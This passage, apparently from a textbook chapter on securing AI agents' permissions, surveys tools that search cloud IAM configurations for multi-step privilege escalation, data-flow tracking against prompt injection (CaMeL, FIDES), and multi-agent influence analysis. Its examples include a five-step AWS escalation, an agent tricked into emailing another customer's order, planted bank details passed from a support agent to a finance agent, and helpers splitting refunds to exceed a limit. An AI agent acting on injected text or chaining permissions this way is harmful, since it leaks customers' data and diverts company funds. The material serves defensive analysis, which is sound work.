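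Neither restriction suits most real systems. Even creating a file usually takes two operations, one to create it and another to assign its owner. But other designs can be much easier to analyze. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, cites a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year. The time needed to analyze it grows only in proportion to its size.

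The 1976 theorem rules out a single method that works for every system, but an analyst may still prove a particular system secure. Harrison and colleagues explicitly rejected the broader reading, which people sometimes adopt, that no system can be proved secure. Real computers can also hold only a finite number of objects, which makes the question decidable, though not easy. Even a PSPACE-complete problem can be manageable in practice, as Zelkova's is.

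The theorem doesn't apply to the shop's support agent, because none of its tools can change a policy. It matters for agents that manage cloud accounts. If their work allows it, a simple way to avoid the problem is to deny them every permission that lets them change permissions.

### Searching for multi-step attacks

Cloud security researchers avoid the theorem by analyzing a simplified, finite model of one account. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give an example with two departments. An administrator's role in department 2 may create and change roles whose names start with `dept2/`, but may not change itself. A storage bucket of classified files allows only roles from department 1 to read them. An intruder who has taken over the administrator's role can still reach the files in five steps:

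1. Create a new role in department 2.
2. Give that role full control over storage.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the bucket's policy.
5. Read the files.

Neither policy looks obviously wrong or allows everything. An analyzer that checked only current permissions would correctly report that the administrator can't read the files.

Model checking is a method for exploring all the states a system can reach. The researchers describe the account's starting permissions, the effect of each AWS action and the intruder's target as logical formulas. A solver then looks for an attack of one step, then two, and so on. If it finds one, it returns the steps. At each length, it also tries to prove that a longer attack is impossible, which would let it stop.

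The model stays finite because it leaves out details that don't affect the answer. For instance, an intruder who can rewrite a policy always grants themselves as much as possible in the model, so it doesn't have to include every policy they could write. Shevrin and Margalit report that the method finds attacks of up to five steps in under a minute, in accounts with hundreds of resources. It can't find an attack that uses an AWS action missing from the model, so a "no attack" result is reliable only if the model includes every relevant action.

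Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2024), in *CloudLens*, use planning software instead. The planner receives a starting situation, possible actions and a goal, such as deleting important data or gaining an administrator's permissions. It then looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the least effort. They ran their tool on the AWS configurations of 14 companies and found 507 users without administrator permissions whose accounts an intruder could use for at least one kind of attack.

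That number is weaker evidence about long chains than it seems. Most of the plans had only two or three actions, and the planner counts choosing which user to compromise as one of them. In one "three-step" attack, a user who already has full control of a bucket deletes it. Most of these short plans rely on ordinary broad grants, which simpler tools can find. Planning is most useful for finding longer attacks, in which an intruder gathers permissions from several roles or groups. But the planning problem is NP-hard, and the planner sometimes ran out of memory on large accounts, so the researchers had to divide them up. Dividing an account could hide an attack that crosses from one part to another.

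*TAC* (2023) describes a third approach, in which software repeatedly applies 219 templates for ways to gain permissions until it finds nothing new. Another version starts with an incomplete description of the account and requests more details as it runs.

The same methods could check an agent's tools. An analyst would treat the agent as the intruder, describe the effect of each tool and ask whether any sequence of tool calls could produce a forbidden result, such as a customer's data leaving the company. This is realistic for an agent with a dozen well-defined tools. AWS documents its actions, but nobody can write down everything a command might do, so the analysis is much less realistic for an agent with a command line.

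### Following the data

Suppose a customer asks about order A-1001 and adds, "Please also send me the details of A-1002", which is someone else's order. The agent looks up both orders and emails the details to the customer. The policy allows the agent to look up any order and to email this customer. The harm comes from data passing from the second lookup to the email, which a rule that checks one call at a time can't detect.

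A stateful rule could forbid all email after the agent has read an order. This would prevent the leak but also keep the support agent from doing its job. A more precise rule would let the agent send an order's details only to the address on that order. To enforce it, the software has to track which order each part of the email came from.

Hong and colleagues mention several systems that track data in this way. FIDES labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. CaMeL, a research system designed to resist prompt injection, separates the choice of actions from the data those actions use:

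1. One model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text, such as a delivery date from an email.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the rules.

An attacker's email can therefore change a value in the plan but can't add a step to it. If a value came from order A-1002, the software can refuse to send it to the customer who placed order A-1001, whatever the text looks like. By contrast, a rule on `send_email` alone receives the text with no record of where it came from.

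This protection requires someone to label the sources and write rules for where each kind of data may go. The system also has to run more than one model and a special program interpreter. Like Conseca, CaMeL can't prepare properly for a task whose instructions are in an email that the first model isn't allowed to read.

Tracking is also harder in an ordinary agent, where a single model reads everything and then writes the email. Any sentence might depend on anything the model has read, so the software would have to mark the whole email as containing data from both orders. It would then block a harmless reply about A-1001. This is Schneider's result in practice, since a monitor can't enforce a ban on leaks exactly but can enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless messages.

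Even strict tracking can miss a leak. If an agent sends a thank-you note only to customers whose neighbour has spent more than $500, the note contains nothing secret, but its arrival reveals that the neighbour spent more than that amount. Researchers call this an implicit flow, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it makes full enforcement difficult.

### When agents work together

One agent can also influence another through data. Suppose the shop has a second agent, in its finance department, that pays suppliers. The support agent has no permission to make payments, but it can add notes to orders, which the finance agent reads. A fraudster writes to customer support with "new bank details" for the company that makes the lamps. The support agent copies them into a note, and the finance agent sends the next payment to the fraudster, without either agent exceeding its permissions.

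Surapani and colleagues distinguish a graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where information came from and where it can go. In a well-designed system, a helper agent never has more authority than the agent that called it, but information can still flow from agents with less authority to agents with more. For example, a helper that can only read product reviews has hardly any authority, yet a malicious review it passes on could influence a coordinating agent that has much more.

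Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before a company switches its agents on. The method draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can either write something V can read or exchange messages with V, and if U's possible influence on V reaches a threshold the company chooses.

For influence through shared data, Parisel measures how far apart U's writable resources and V's readable ones are in the company's structure. For two resources, the distance is:

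d = F ÷ 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for sensitive resources. The influence from U to V is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read.

In the shop, order notes belong to customer support and bank details belong to finance. Only the company as a whole contains both, so D is 0. If F is 1.5, the distance is 0.75. If both resources belonged to the same department, D would be 1 and the distance about 0.19. A threshold of 0.5 would produce an arrow from the support agent to the finance agent in the first case but not the second.

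An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. For the support agent, this now includes paying suppliers, which a review of its own permissions would not have listed.

The result is a warning, not a finding that an attack would work. The finance agent might ignore bank details in a note, or a person might approve each change of account. Parisel describes the method as a screen for the design stage and illustrates it with an invented company. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because a reply can carry an injected instruction. If a company lets all its agents message each other and sets a low threshold, every agent will appear to influence every other, and the warning will be useless.

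Several agents can also get around a limit on totals. Suppose a coordinating agent divides a backlog of complaints among ten helpers, and the shop's software keeps a separate total for each. Every helper stays within $1,000, but together they can refund $10,000. To prevent this, the software has to count all their refunds toward one total for the staff member who started the task, which it can do only if each helper's request identifies that person. Shaw found in testing Oathpost that ordinary web requests have no field for this.
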